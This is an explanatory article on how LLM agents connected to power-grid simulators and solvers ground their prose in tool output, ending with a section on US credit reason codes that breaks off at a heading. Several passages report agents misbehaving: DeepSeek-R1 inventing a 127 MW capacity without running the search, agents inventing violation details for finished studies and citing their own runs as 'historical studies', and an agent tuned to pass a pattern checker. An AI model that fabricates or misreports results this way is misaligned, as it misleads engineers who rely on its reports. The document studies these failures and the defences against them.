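# Grounding LLM agents' explanations in simulator and solver output

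## From a simulator run to a sentence: where errors enter

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. A simulator is a program that computes the behaviour of a modelled system, such as the voltages in a power grid or the course of an epidemic. Many simulators contain a solver, the routine that finds a solution to the model's equations or constraints, or reports that it found none. In recent years engineers have begun to connect LLMs to simulators. A user asks a question in ordinary language, the LLM requests a simulation, and the LLM then explains the result in prose. An LLM that runs in a loop like this, requesting operations and reading the results, is an LLM agent.

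Simulators are hard for outsiders to use. Kleiman, Frank and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulation Agent*, a proposal from the consultancy PwC, that even a one-year run at hourly steps yields tens of thousands of data points, and that people who did not build a simulation model struggle to set its inputs. LLMs are poor at doing the computation themselves. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) gave several LLMs data for standard test grids and asked for the full solution without a solver. Claude Opus 4.7 misstated the power on each line by an average of 5.2 megawatts (MW) in a small grid and 68 MW in a larger one. When it could call a solver, its average error fell below 0.003 MW.

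So the solver should do the arithmetic, but the user reads prose written by the agent. A statement is grounded if the recorded output of an executed run supports it. An agent can have a good run on record and still write an ungrounded sentence about it.

### How an agent calls a simulator

The model can request a simulator run, but an application executes it. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model the user's question and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The application runs the code with those arguments. It then sends back the output, labelled with the identifier of the call that produced it. Finally, the model writes its answer or requests another call.

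A tool here is a single operation. *Grid-Orch* (2026), a system for simulating local distribution grids, gives the examples of solving a power flow and reading one voltage. The developer describes each tool's arguments in a JSON schema, which lists which fields must appear and what type of value each may hold. JSON is a plain-text format of named fields and values.

In a short example from Rojas and colleagues, the user asks the agent to load a standard 14-bus test grid, compute its power flow and report any voltage violations. (A bus is a point in the grid where lines, generators and loads connect.) The agent makes three calls: one loads the case, one runs the power flow, and one compares the voltages with a lower limit of 0.95 and an upper limit of 1.05 times the nominal voltage. The output shows that the calculation converged after four iterations and that three buses exceed the upper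 limit, at 1.070, 1.062 and 1.090. The agent's answer repeats those figures in two or three sentences.

The language model turns the question into arguments and the output into an answer. Ordinary software handles the steps in between and determines how much the model sees. Kleiman and colleagues found that giving the agent raw output files was ineffective because the files were large and lacked context, so they added a tool that condenses them into a JSON summary of key indicators. The agent then can't use anything the summary omits in its explanation unless it makes a further query.

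Some designs let the model handle more of the steps between the simulator run and the sentence. In *PFAgent* (2026), another grid system, the LLM writes a Python script, and the software runs it against the simulator. The script then prints a JSON report for both the user and an automatic checker. Because the model wrote the code that fills in the fields, a script that reads the wrong column can put a wrong value in a well-formed report. *PFAgent* keeps the generated code in the session log, where a reviewer can find the mistake.

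### What a schema guarantees

Asking for JSON makes a model's output predictable, but developers often believe it also makes the output trustworthy. In a companion guide, *Structured outputs*, OpenAI promises that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value outside a fixed list of options. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains how this is possible. As the model generates the arguments of a tool call, the software limits it at every step to text that keeps the result valid under the schema.

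A schema constrains only the form of the output. If it requires a whole number for the bus, 14 and 41 are equally valid. It can also set a minimum and a maximum, which would reject a line loading of 11,800% but accept 112% where the simulator computed 118%. OpenAI warns that structured output can still contain mistakes, and that a model may make up content to fill the fields if the input is unrelated to the schema. Google's *Structured outputs* tells developers to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs".

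Rojas and colleagues give an example of such an output. They asked GPT-4o, without any tool, for four quantities describing three electrical loads in parallel, each quantity in its own field. The model got three right: 900 watts of active power, 913.2 volt-amperes of apparent power, and the power factor. It gave the fourth, reactive power, as 100 var (the unit of reactive power), although its own figures imply √(913.2² − 900²) ≈ 154.7 var. The wrong field is formatted like the others, so a reader would have to redo the calculation to notice the error.

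A JSON field can therefore serve as a reference for checking the prose when the simulator's code computed the value and filled it in, whereas a value filled in by a model is a prediction. For grounding, a structured report means a result written by the software that ran the study, in named fields such as decision, element, value and limit.

Schemas are useful for inputs too. The server in *Grid-Orch* validates each call before executing it, and a failed call returns a hint such as "load the circuit first", so the model can correct the order of its steps. This catches malformed calls and calls made too early, but not a well-formed call about the wrong bus.

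### Three conditions for a reliable explanation

A reader can rely on an explanation when the run matches the question, the result is sound, and the sentence matches the result. Checking one of these conditions reveals little about the other two.

The match between run and question depends on the arguments. In the 14-bus example the agent passed an upper voltage limit of 1.05. Had it passed 1.10, a value that some studies allow after an equipment failure, the same grid would have produced an empty list, and the sentence "there are no over-voltages" would have reported that list faithfully. Kleiman and colleagues give less obvious cases from business simulations, such as an input called "choiceFunction" that takes the value 1, 2 or 3, each standing for a different algorithm. A user or an agent that picks the wrong number gets a valid simulation of another scenario. (JutulGPT, an agent for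 reservoir simulation, is a full case of this problem.)

How often agents make this mistake depends heavily on the task. In a test of electric-vehicle charging schedules over 20 days of real data, Rojas and colleagues report no mis-parsed tool calls with either of two models. That is encouraging, but the requests all had the same form, giving arrival, departure, energy and maximum power. The researchers could also compare every schedule with one that the solver had computed directly from the structured data, a check that isn't available in daily use.

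Whether a result is sound depends on the simulator and its data. A power-flow solver searches for voltages that satisfy the grid's equations. Sometimes it fails to converge, and its last values then do not describe a possible state of the grid. According to Rojas and colleagues, the most damaging error of this class is to report such a failure as a successful solution. They use "trusted tool" to mean a program whose assumptions are explicit and whose output an engineer can test for convergence and consistency, not one that is infallible. If someone entered the wrong capacity for a line, for example, the solver can still converge on a wrong answer.

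The third condition, that the sentence matches the result, is the easiest to state as a rule. *GridMind* (2025), a grid agent whose name differs by a hyphen from that of the later Grid-Mind, sets the aim that every number in the narrative should correspond to a field in a stored tool output. Rojas and colleagues turn a similar aim into a score. Let r₁ to r_K be the numbers in the written answer and z₁ to z_K the corresponding values from the tool. Then

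Faith = (1/K) · Σ 1[ |r_k − z_k| ≤ ε_k ],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two values agree within a tolerance ε_k and 0 if they do not. The suggested tolerances are 0.001 for voltages, as a fraction of nominal, and 1% for the flow on a line. A score of 1 means that every number in the answer agrees with its source.

The score's formula covers only numbers. The same authors observe that an agent can omit a violation or overstate how far a result is valid even when the solver call was correct, and neither error has to involve a wrong number. As a faithfulness check on their power-flow agent, they also cite how closely the power entering and leaving each bus balances. The mismatch is under a millionth of a megawatt. But they compute it from the solver's full-precision solution, before any rounding for the report, so a miscopied voltage in the final paragraph would not change it.

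### A constructed report and six sentences about it

The report below is a constructed example. No simulator produced it, and the grid does not exist. Its fields follow the pattern that *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes for an agent that assesses grid connections and reports reason codes. A reason code is an entry from a fixed list of reasons for a decision.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request | 50 MW solar plant at bus 14 |
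| Decision | reject |
| Reason code | NEW_OVERLOAD_AFTER_OUTAGE |
| Overloaded element | line 12–14 |
| Outage | loss of line 13–15 |
| Loading | 118% |
| Limit | 110% |
| Margin | −7.3% |
| Stability run | not made |

Line 12–14 runs between buses (connection points) 12 and 14. Line loading is the flow on a line as a percentage of its rated capacity. An outage test removes one line or other piece of equipment from the model at a time and recomputes the flows on the rest. The limit here is 110% because this test allows a moderate overload in an emergency. The margin is the limit minus the loading, divided by the limit, which here is (110 − 118)/110 = −7.3%. NEW in the code means that the same outage causes no overload without the plant.

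An agent that has read this report might write any of the following:

1. "The 50 MW solar plant at bus 14 fails the outage test: line 12–14 reaches 118% of its rating after the loss of line 13–15, and the limit is 110%."
2. "Line 12–14 reaches 112% of its rating after the loss of line 13–15, above the limit of 110%."
3. "After the outage, line 13–15 reaches 118% of its rating, above the limit of 110%."
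4. "Line 12–14 overloads because the plant's power has no other short route to the city once line 13–15 is out."
5. "A 40 MW plant at the same bus would be approved."
6. "No stability problem was found."

Sentence 1 is correct in that each part of it matches a field in the report, but it explains no more than the report does. It attributes the rejection to a value that exceeded a limit in a particular test.

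Sentence 1 can be grounded and still be false of the real grid, for example if the owner has since fitted line 12–14 with heavier cable and nobody has updated the model. An agent may also guess correctly, which produces a sentence that is true but not grounded. Numbering can cause errors too. If the simulator numbers its buses from zero and the engineer's wall map numbers them from one, the engineer will look at the wrong line even though every figure in the answer agrees with the record.

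Sentence 1 also doesn't show why the model wrote it. The model may have read the report and put it into words, but a model can also produce a correct figure from memory. Rojas and colleagues randomly altered the loads and generator settings in their test grids because the standard versions probably appear in the models' training data. An explanation of the rejection describes the grid and the rule, so it doesn't explain the model's behaviour. To test an explanation of that behaviour, a researcher would have to do something like change the 118 in the report and see whether the sentence changes with it.

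The only error in sentence 2 is a wrong number. It is hard to catch by reading because 112% also exceeds 110%, so the verdict still follows. But an engineer who reads that the excess is two percentage points may plan only a minor adjustment to the project, when the computed excess is eight.

Every number and line name in sentence 3 appears in the report, but the sentence combines them wrongly. The test removed line 13–15, so that line carries nothing. A check that only searches the output for "118" would accept the sentence, and an owner who believed it might pay to reinforce the wrong line.

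The problem with sentence 4 is harder to see because an experienced engineer might offer the same kind of explanation, and it could well be right. But the report does not trace where the plant's power goes, and it mentions no city. Rojas and colleagues give an example in which a model attributes an over-voltage to rooftop solar power flowing back towards the substation, but the prompt in that case had included the light load and the strong solar output near the bus. To support sentence 4, the agent would need the flows on the neighbouring lines or another run with a different network.

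Sentence 5 is a counterfactual claim because it states what the result would have been under a different input. Nobody ran the study at 40 MW, and the report from the existing run is consistent with either a pass or a failure at that size. Assume, for simplicity, that the loading of line 12–14 after the outage rises linearly with the size of the plant. If the loading would be 108% without the plant, each megawatt adds 0.2 percentage points, and a 40 MW plant brings it to 116%, which fails. If it would be 68% without the plant, each megawatt adds a full point, and 40 MW brings it to 108%, which passes this test.

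Sentence 6 is the most misleading of the six because it is literally true. A stability run simulates the seconds after a fault to see whether the generators stay in step with one another. The agent made no such run, so it found no problem, but a reader will assume that someone looked. The accurate wording is "the agent did not study stability", and a schema can help enforce it. If the report must contain a stability field whose only permitted entries are "passed", "failed" and "not made", a checker can compare the sentence with a recorded value. The checker can't do this if the report omits studies that did not take place.

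## Grid-Mind: a grid-connection agent that reports reason codes

Before a solar farm, battery or data centre can connect to a transmission grid, engineers have to study how it would change the voltages and line flows around it. According to Shamseldein, the average study had lengthened from 2.1 to 5.0 years as of 2023, and more than 2,600 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting in US queues. Shamseldein released Grid-Mind as a preprint in February 2026 to show how an LLM agent could run these studies on request.

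A user might ask whether a 50 MW solar plant can connect at bus 14. The language model extracts the bus, the size and the type of plant, and calls a tool that runs the study. It has eleven tools and can make up to five rounds of calls before it answers. Fixed rules determine the verdict from the simulation results. The model can't change that verdict in the report, but it can describe it wrongly.

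### Four stages of study

The study starts with a power flow, which computes the steady state of the grid with the new project connected. The project passes if the calculation converges, every voltage lies between 0.95 and 1.05 times nominal, and no line exceeds its normal rating. A result within 0.01 of a voltage limit, or within 5% of a line's limit, counts as borderline.

The single-outage test comes next and uses wider emergency limits: voltages may range from 0.90 to 1.10, and lines may reach 110%. By default, the project fails only if it introduces failures that the grid didn't already have. If a line already reaches 125% after some outage and the new plant pushes it to 135%, the project passes, unless the engineer has switched on an option that also fails projects for worsening an existing violation by more than 2%. An approval therefore means "no new failures", and an agent would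 be overstating it if it wrote "the grid withstands any single outage with the plant connected".

The third stage tests transient stability. The simulator applies a short circuit of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the point where the project connects and tracks the generators for ten seconds. The project passes if the run completes and the generators' rotor angles end up no more than one full turn (2π radians) apart. A grid company would normally require more. Shamseldein mentions limits on how quickly the voltage recovers and how far the frequency drops, but Grid-Mind tests neither.

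The last stage, electromagnetic screening, concerns inverters, the power electronics through which solar farms, wind farms and batteries feed the grid. Inverters can misbehave where the grid is weak. The stage measures strength by the short-circuit ratio,

SCR = S_sc / S_IBR,

where S_sc is the power that would flow into a short circuit at the bus and S_IBR is the size of the inverter-based plant. A ratio below 3 fails. If S_sc is 600 megavolt-amperes (MVA), for instance, a plant of 150 MVA has a ratio of 4 and passes, while one of 250 MVA has a ratio of 2.4 and fails. Grid-Mind estimates S_sc from the electrical model of the network. When the simulator doesn't expose the necessary data, it falls back on a rule of thumb based on the size of the system. A sentence that quotes the ratio reads the same in both cases, although the evidence behind it is much weaker in the second.

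The stability and electromagnetic stages run only for inverter-based projects, and only if the user has enabled them. A conventional gas-fired generator goes through neither stage, so its approval contains no information about stability, and it would be misleading to report that "no stability problem was found".

### From violation record to explanation

In the power-flow and outage stages, a program called the violation inspector compares each simulated value with its limit. For every violation, it records the element's type and number, the kind of violation, the observed value, the limit and the percentage margin.

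Grid-Mind then assembles a report with the result of each stage, the violations, a recommendation (approve, reject or borderline) and reason codes. The language model writes its explanation from this report. A program can also count or compare the codes across projects. The paper doesn't list the codes, so readers can't judge how finely they distinguish between failures. However fine the distinctions, a code classifies an outcome but doesn't trace how it came about, and US lenders' reason codes have the same weakness.

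The prompt also encourages the model to add engineering judgement. Shamseldein's examples are that a margin of −2.1% is "relatively mild" and that 50 MW is substantial for a given bus. Such remarks can help a developer decide what to do next, but no field in the report contains the word "mild". The design requires specific values to come from a simulation but lets the model interpret them using its general knowledge. The causal explanation in sentence 4, about power with no other route to the city, is allowed because it contains no number.

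### Searching for the largest project that passes

Developers often want to know how many megawatts a bus could take. Grid-Mind finds this limit with a bisection search. It runs the full study at the midpoint of a range, for example at 250 MW in a range from 0 to 500 MW. If the project fails, the search continues in the lower half, and if it passes, in the upper half. The search stops when the remaining interval is narrower than 1 MW, which takes eight or nine studies.

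Bisection relies on monotonicity, meaning that if a project of one size fails, every larger one fails too. Real grids can break this rule. Suppose the voltage at a remote bus is slightly too low. A small plant leaves it too low and fails the power-flow stage. A plant of 40 to 60 MW raises the voltage into the permitted band and passes, and anything bigger overloads a line. The search would try 250, 125, 62.5 and 31.25 MW, all of which fail, then continue downwards and find no capacity, even though a 50 MW plant would pass.

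Shamseldein added a check for this. If a larger project passes after a smaller one has failed, the tool records the contradiction, scans the range in coarse steps and reports the largest size that passed. Bisection midpoints can never produce that contradiction, though, because after a failure every later midpoint is smaller. The check would need extra runs, such as one at the top of the range, and the paper doesn't describe any. The fallback scan can also lead to a false explanation. If 30 MW fails and 50 MW passes, the tool correctly reports 50 MW as the largest size that passed, but it would be false to say that the bus can take any project up to 50 MW.

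At the boundary, the tool returns a structured rejection explanation. It includes the limiting factor (a steady-state violation, a failed outage test or a calculation that did not converge), the stages that failed, and any violations the project caused, each with its element, type, value and limit. This is better evidence of why a project fails than a single rejection, because the search has also found a size that passes, so the explanation shows what goes wrong when the project grows past the limit.

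The search can also ground some counterfactual claims, since it runs the study at other sizes. Suppose line 12–14 is the only obstacle to the rejected solar plant. The search would then find a limit near 42 MW if each megawatt adds one percentage point of loading, or near 10 MW if each adds 0.2 points. In either case, the runs would support or refute the claim about a 40 MW plant.

### The 127 MW answer and the three defences

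These tools help only if the language model calls them. During development, Shamseldein asked for the maximum load at bus 14 of the IEEE 118-bus grid, a standard test case. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model trained to reason before it answers, answered about 127 MW without running the capacity search. The search gives 3.9 MW, so the invented figure was roughly 33 times the actual result.

The 3.9 MW figure is less exact than it looks. It matches 500/128 to one decimal place, which is the seventh midpoint of a binary search from 0 to 500 MW whose first six midpoints failed. If the tool used that range and the default tolerance, the next two midpoints, 5.9 and 4.9 MW, must also have failed, so the limit lies somewhere between 3.9 and 4.9 MW. That uncertainty is small compared with 127, but it would matter to someone planning a 4.5 MW project.

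Shamseldein responded with three defences.

Grid-Mind's prompt instructs the model never to state a specific value in megawatts, per unit, MVA or per cent for a grid element unless the value comes from a simulation in the current conversation or a well-known published standard. It also instructs the model not to present earlier runs from the same session as independent evidence. Shamseldein had seen the model cite "historical studies" that were its own runs from a few minutes before. Both rules depend on the model following them.

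**Forced routing** uses a rule-based classifier to catch capacity questions before the language model sees them. The classifier recognises questions about the capacity of a named bus and about which bus has the most capacity. For these, the software calls the search itself or asks the user for a missing input, such as the type of project, so the model cannot guess. Shamseldein lists this defence as bypass-proof, but that is true only of questions the classifier recognises, and an unusually phrased question goes to the model in the normal way.

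After the model has written its answer, a program searches the text for patterns such as "X MW", "X pu" (per unit) or "capacity is X". It skips a match if a safe phrase, such as a reference to a standard value, appears within a 150-character window. If any matches remain and no analytical tool has run in that turn, the program appends a warning that tells the user to request a simulation. Calls that only list or switch simulators don't count as analysis.

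The scan would have put a warning under the 127 MW answer but left the number in place. Its weakness is that once any analytical tool has run, it accepts every number in the answer, whether or not the number came from that tool. A model that runs a power flow gets no warning if it then writes 112% where the report has 118%, or if it makes up a capacity.

The scan can also attach a warning to a correct number, for example when a user asks a follow-up question and the model correctly repeats a figure from an earlier turn without running a tool in the current one. The scan detects whether the agent has done some analysis recently, which is a reasonable test for the failure that Shamseldein observed but a poor test of whether a given number is right.

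### What the tests measured

The main test gave the agent 50 requests about the 118-bus grid, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model. The agent selected the right tool, or correctly selected none, in 42 of them (84.0%). The score covers tool selection and not the explanation, so the agent still gets the point if it runs the right study and then misreports the result.

The agent did worse on complete requests than on incomplete ones. When the user specified everything, it succeeded on 5 of 8 requests to connect a load and 6 of 8 to connect a generator. When the user left something out, it asked for the missing item all 15 times. An earlier version succeeded on only 2 of those 15, partly because it filled gaps with assumed values and ran the study. Shamseldein fixed this by making the agent stricter about asking, and most of the remaining errors come from unnecessary questions. In a small pilot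 with GPT-4o, the agent kept asking for confirmation and ran no studies for the 8 complete requests.

The stricter agent is probably still better. An unnecessary question takes the user a minute to answer, whereas if the agent assumes the wrong project type, the study gives a sound result about the wrong project.

To test the defences, Shamseldein ran the agent with and without forced routing and the scan. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each received 8 capacity questions, and DeepSeek-V3 also received 2 other questions. Both models called the capacity search every time, even without the two defences, and the fabrication rate was 0% in every condition. Because the agent never fabricated results even without the defences, the experiment can't show that they prevent fabrication. Shamseldein says only that the result doesn't establish robustness in the worst case, which understates this limitation.

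The zero is weak evidence for other reasons too. The test had only eight questions, and a model that skipped the tool 31% of the time would still use it on all eight about once in twenty attempts, if the questions were independent. The prompt rules stayed on throughout, so they may account for the result. Shamseldein also counted fabrications with the system's own scanner, which ignores numbers in any turn where an analytical tool has run. The tool ran for every capacity question, so the scanner could not have found a misquoted limit in any answer. The experiment does show a gain in speed. With both defences on, the average response time fell from 36 to 25 seconds for DeepSeek-V3 and from 94 to 28 seconds for DeepSeek-R1.

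During development, the agent sometimes answered follow-up questions about a finished study by inventing plausible violation details instead of retrieving the stored results. The paper lists this failure but doesn't say how often it happened. It is worse than the 127 MW answer in one way, because a real study exists and the user has good reason to think the agent is quoting it.

The memory design may contribute. Grid-Mind stores each study's bus, size, type, approval status, violation count and a readable summary, but the stored fields do not include the individual violations. If a user later asks which line overloaded, the agent can answer from the stored record only if the summary mentions it. The agent scored 5 out of 5 on follow-up questions in the main test, but again that score measures the choice of tool, not the details in the answer.

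A second suite of 56 conversations does score content. Keywords and factual accuracy make up 35% of the mark, the choice of action 50% and the format 15%. The agent passed 49 of the 56. However, an LLM also reads the failed conversations and writes short lessons, which the software adds to Grid-Mind's prompt. Passing the suite therefore suggests that old errors haven't returned, but it isn't an independent test.

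Shamseldein acknowledges most of these limits. The stability and electromagnetic criteria are screening rules, and nobody has yet compared Grid-Mind's numbers with reference studies from the software that utilities use on large realistic grids, so only Grid-Mind's own tool has "verified" the 3.9 MW. No outside party has set the test questions. The scan may miss a number in an unusual phrasing, and it doesn't trace each number to the tool call that produced it. Shamseldein proposes tracing them by similarity of meaning, using numerical representations of text. That could help with paraphrases, but if a copied figure has changed from 118 to 112, a program can catch the error more simply by comparing the figure with the original field, as Proof-Carrying Numbers does.

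### How later grid agents score their numbers

Several groups have since built grid agents with more careful numerical tests. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) justifies testing by execution on the grounds that correctness in power engineering is "a physical property, not a textual one". That is true of a power flow, but an explanation also has to be correct as text, and the newer tests mostly don't check this.

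*PFAgent*, the system in which the model writes a Python script, has the most direct numerical check. A separate module loads the same grid, applies the same changes, runs its own power flow and checks that the values in the agent's JSON report match its own to within 0.0001. This catches a script that reads the wrong column, which comparing the prose with the report would miss. The check accounts for 25 of 100 points. The other 75 cover criteria such as whether the code runs and whether earlier changes persist. None of them depends on the agent's prose, even though the abstract lists explanation quality among the things evaluated.

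*PFAgent* uses "grounding" in a different sense, as the name of a score that checks whether the code contains the expected commands. On a suite of 164 three-turn conversations, the best version of the agent passed only 61%, even though its average score was 99.14 out of 100. Nearly all the failures came from commands that were correct but differed from the expected pattern. After the developers added rules to the prompt, the agent passed every conversation in the same suite. Much of that improvement reflects closer agreement with the checker rather than better engineering.

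Rojas and colleagues also call their power-flow agent PFAgent, but it is a separate system. Their tutorial defines the number-by-number faithfulness score and a safe-failure rate, which is the share of runs failing verification in which the agent reports the failure and withholds its numbers. Their power-flow case study reports neither metric. It compares voltages and flows with the solver's solution, which is good evidence that the right values reach the agent's output, but it does not score the agent's sentences.

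Multiple-choice questions make scoring easier still. In *VeraGrid-Agent*, Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi (2026) gave seven language models 150 four-option questions about a small distribution grid. The models got 41.3 to 49.3% right without a solver and 97.3 to 100% with one. The solver tool returns a table of contents instead of the whole solution, and the agent reads the parts it needs, so a reviewer can trace a value to a line in the results file.

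Only 8 of the 1,050 answers with the solver were wrong. In one case the model hadn't called any tool, and in the other seven the run succeeded but the model misinterpreted it, for instance by adding up losses at only one end of each line. Seven errors are too few to generalise from, but they are all of the kind that Grid-Mind's scan doesn't catch. In *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark for questions about power-system devices, many failures also occurred after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. Tripathi and colleagues use multiple-choice questions and score the chosen letter, so a wrong figure in the reasoning doesn't lower the score if the letter is right.

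*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to scoring whether a claim is backed by a simulation run. Its agents look for dangerous pairs of line outages in a 39-bus grid. An agent may simulate 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs and submit a list of 20. A hidden evaluator has computed all 1,035. The main score, evidence-backed recall, is the share of the 20 worst pairs that the agent both simulated and submitted.

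GPT-5.5, the best of the four language models, backed every pair it submitted with a simulation, but its recall was only 0.300. A simple rule that picks the lines already carrying the most power scored 0.519. So a report can be fully grounded and still miss most of what the reader needs to know. Command-R, a smaller model, found 13% of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit its list, so its score fell to 0.019.

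Mylonas and colleagues also define a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous pairs missing from the agent's evidence-backed list. This is a useful measure because an omission can do more harm than a wrong number. In this pilot, however, even a perfect agent would miss 32 of the 52 pairs the evaluator counts as dangerous, or 62%, because the list has room for only 20. The published results don't include the rate. The pilot also uses a simplified power flow that ignores voltages. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to dynamic studies, where one of the tasks is to find faults in the grid model itself.

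### Grid-Mind and the six sentences

Grid-Mind's scan would treat the six sentences about the rejected solar plant differently depending on when the agent wrote them. The table assumes the scan looks only for the paper's example patterns, none of which is a percentage.

| Sentence | Written right after the study | Written in a later turn, with no tool call |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct account of the 50 MW plant | no warning | warning |
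| 2. 112% instead of 118% | no warning | no warning |
| 3. Wrong line | no warning | no warning |
| 4. Unsupported cause | no warning | no warning |
| 5. "A 40 MW plant would be approved" | no warning | warning |
| 6. "No stability problem was found" | no warning | no warning |

Right after the study, the scan catches none of the five faulty sentences. In a later turn, it catches only sentence 5 of the faulty sentences, because "40 MW" matches a pattern. It also flags sentence 1, which is correct but contains "50 MW". If the scan also looked for percentages, it would flag sentences 2 and 3 in the later turn, but it still couldn't distinguish them from sentence 1.

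The other defences do little here. The prompt rules forbid the 112% figure, but a model that has misread the report won't detect that it is breaking them. Forced routing would resolve the claim in sentence 5 if the user asked for the maximum capacity at bus 14, but not if the model adds the claim unprompted while explaining the rejection.

Grid-Mind also returns the report with the answer, so a careful user can check one against the other. The report shows that the loading is 118%, that the overloaded line is 12–14, and which stages the study included. The software has these same fields when it scans the answer, but it doesn't compare them with the text.

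## Reason codes in US lending: what a fixed list of reasons can and cannot show

US lenders were choosing reasons from standard lists long before grid agents did. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires lenders to tell applicants why they were turned down. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) dates the official guidance on choosing those reasons to 1985, so lenders, regulators and researchers have had decades to find out where the method fails.

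### What Regulation B requires

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the act. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications* of its Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of a denial within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either state the specific, principal reasons for the denial or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or that the denial followed from its policies.

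The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even one whose connection with credit is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. The commentary sets no number of reasons and only advises that more than four are unlikely to help, though *Hidden Assumptions* treats four as the legal maximum.

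The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. By that standard, "loading of line 12–14" would be a sufficient reason for rejecting the solar plant, even if the explanation gave neither the loading value nor the limit.

The CFPB's sample form has a checklist of 23 reasons, followed by "Other, specify". Some are narrow, such as "Bankruptcy" and "Length of employment", while others are broad. "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" covers both a payment missed last month and a loan that went unpaid years ago. A lender may not tick the closest entry if that entry isn't the factor it used. For instance, a lender that considers references only from banks must write "insufficient bank references", although the form offers only "credit references".

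### The circulars on complex models

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a lender owes the same notice whatever technology it uses, even if it doesn't understand its own model well enough to write one. Circular 2023-03, which the CFPB (2024) reprinted in the Federal Register, covered the checklist. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, giving the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not satisfy the law. Nor would "purchasing history" if the lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the kind of shop they used.

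The CFPB later withdrew both, on 12 May 2025 according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The notice, quoted by America's Credit Unions in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but rules out enforcing or relying on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center, summarising the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), notes that the notice does not dispute the content of any of the withdrawn documents.

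Lenders' duties stayed the same, because the circulars were statements of policy and imposed no requirements of their own. The central rules in the 2023 circular are quoted from the regulation, its commentary and its appendix. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the core changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. They took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor*. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a copy of the appendix last checked for updates on 24 August 2026, still contains the rule against ticking the closest entry. Lenders have lost only the regulator's published view of borderline cases such as the applicant's profession.

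### From a score to a ranked list of reasons

In a traditional scorecard, an applicant earns points on each factor, and the lender approves anyone whose total reaches the passing score. To find the reasons for a denial, the lender subtracts the applicant's points on each factor from a baseline for that factor. It then looks up the reason codes for the factors with the largest shortfalls.

Under the commentary, a lender can use as a baseline either the average points of applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing score or the average points of all applicants. A lender can also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. The table shows a constructed example in which the passing score is 150 and the applicant has 130.

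| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, barely passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 66 | 26 |
| Card balances | 30 | 47 | 17 | 50 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 28 | 3 | 35 | 10 |
| Recent inquiries | 35 | 32 | −3 | 34 | −1 |
| Total | 130 | 152 | 22 | 185 | 55 |

This applicant's main problem is card balances if the baseline is people who barely passed, but payment history if the baseline is everyone. Many people who barely pass have also missed payments, so this applicant's payment history doesn't stand out among them. Both rankings are correct, and the commentary permits both. The choice of baseline wouldn't change which reasons appear in a letter that gives three, but it would change the reason in a letter that gives only one.

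Machine-learning models don't assign separate points to each factor, so lenders need another way to divide up the score. A common choice is the Shapley value. The calculation starts from a passing applicant's record, swaps in the declined applicant's values one factor at a time, and measures how much each swap changes the score. It then averages each factor's effect over all possible orders of the swaps.

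Suppose a model adds 20 points of risk only when an applicant has both high balances and recent late payments. If the factors are added one at a time, the second accounts for all 20 points and the first for none, so averaging over both orders gives each factor 10. The letter would list two codes of equal weight, and the applicant couldn't tell that the points came from the combination or that fixing either problem would remove all 20.

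*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses a version of the method called B-Shap to explain why an applicant was declined. The lender approves applicants whose estimated probability of default is 0.25 or lower. For this applicant, the age of the credit history accounts for nearly 60% of the gap and the number of credit inquiries in the past 12 months for about 31%. The model also includes inquiries over 24 months, and the two inquiry variables are highly correlated. According to the paper, the greater weight on the 12-month figure may therefore be an artefact. The final explanation gives only "number of inquiries", a coarser reason that avoids the doubtful distinction between the two periods.

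The choice of baseline can change the top reason for these models too. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had just passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap. When they kept the model and the applicant's record the same but compared against passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most.

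Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish a factor's contribution to the score from the information it adds about the risk of default. Once a lender knows someone's payment history and recent inquiries, their use of credit may add little information, even if the model gives it a large weight. A reason code can therefore describe the model accurately but be a poor guide to the borrower's risk, just as a sentence can match a simulation but be wrong about the real grid.

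### Whether the codes match what would change the decision

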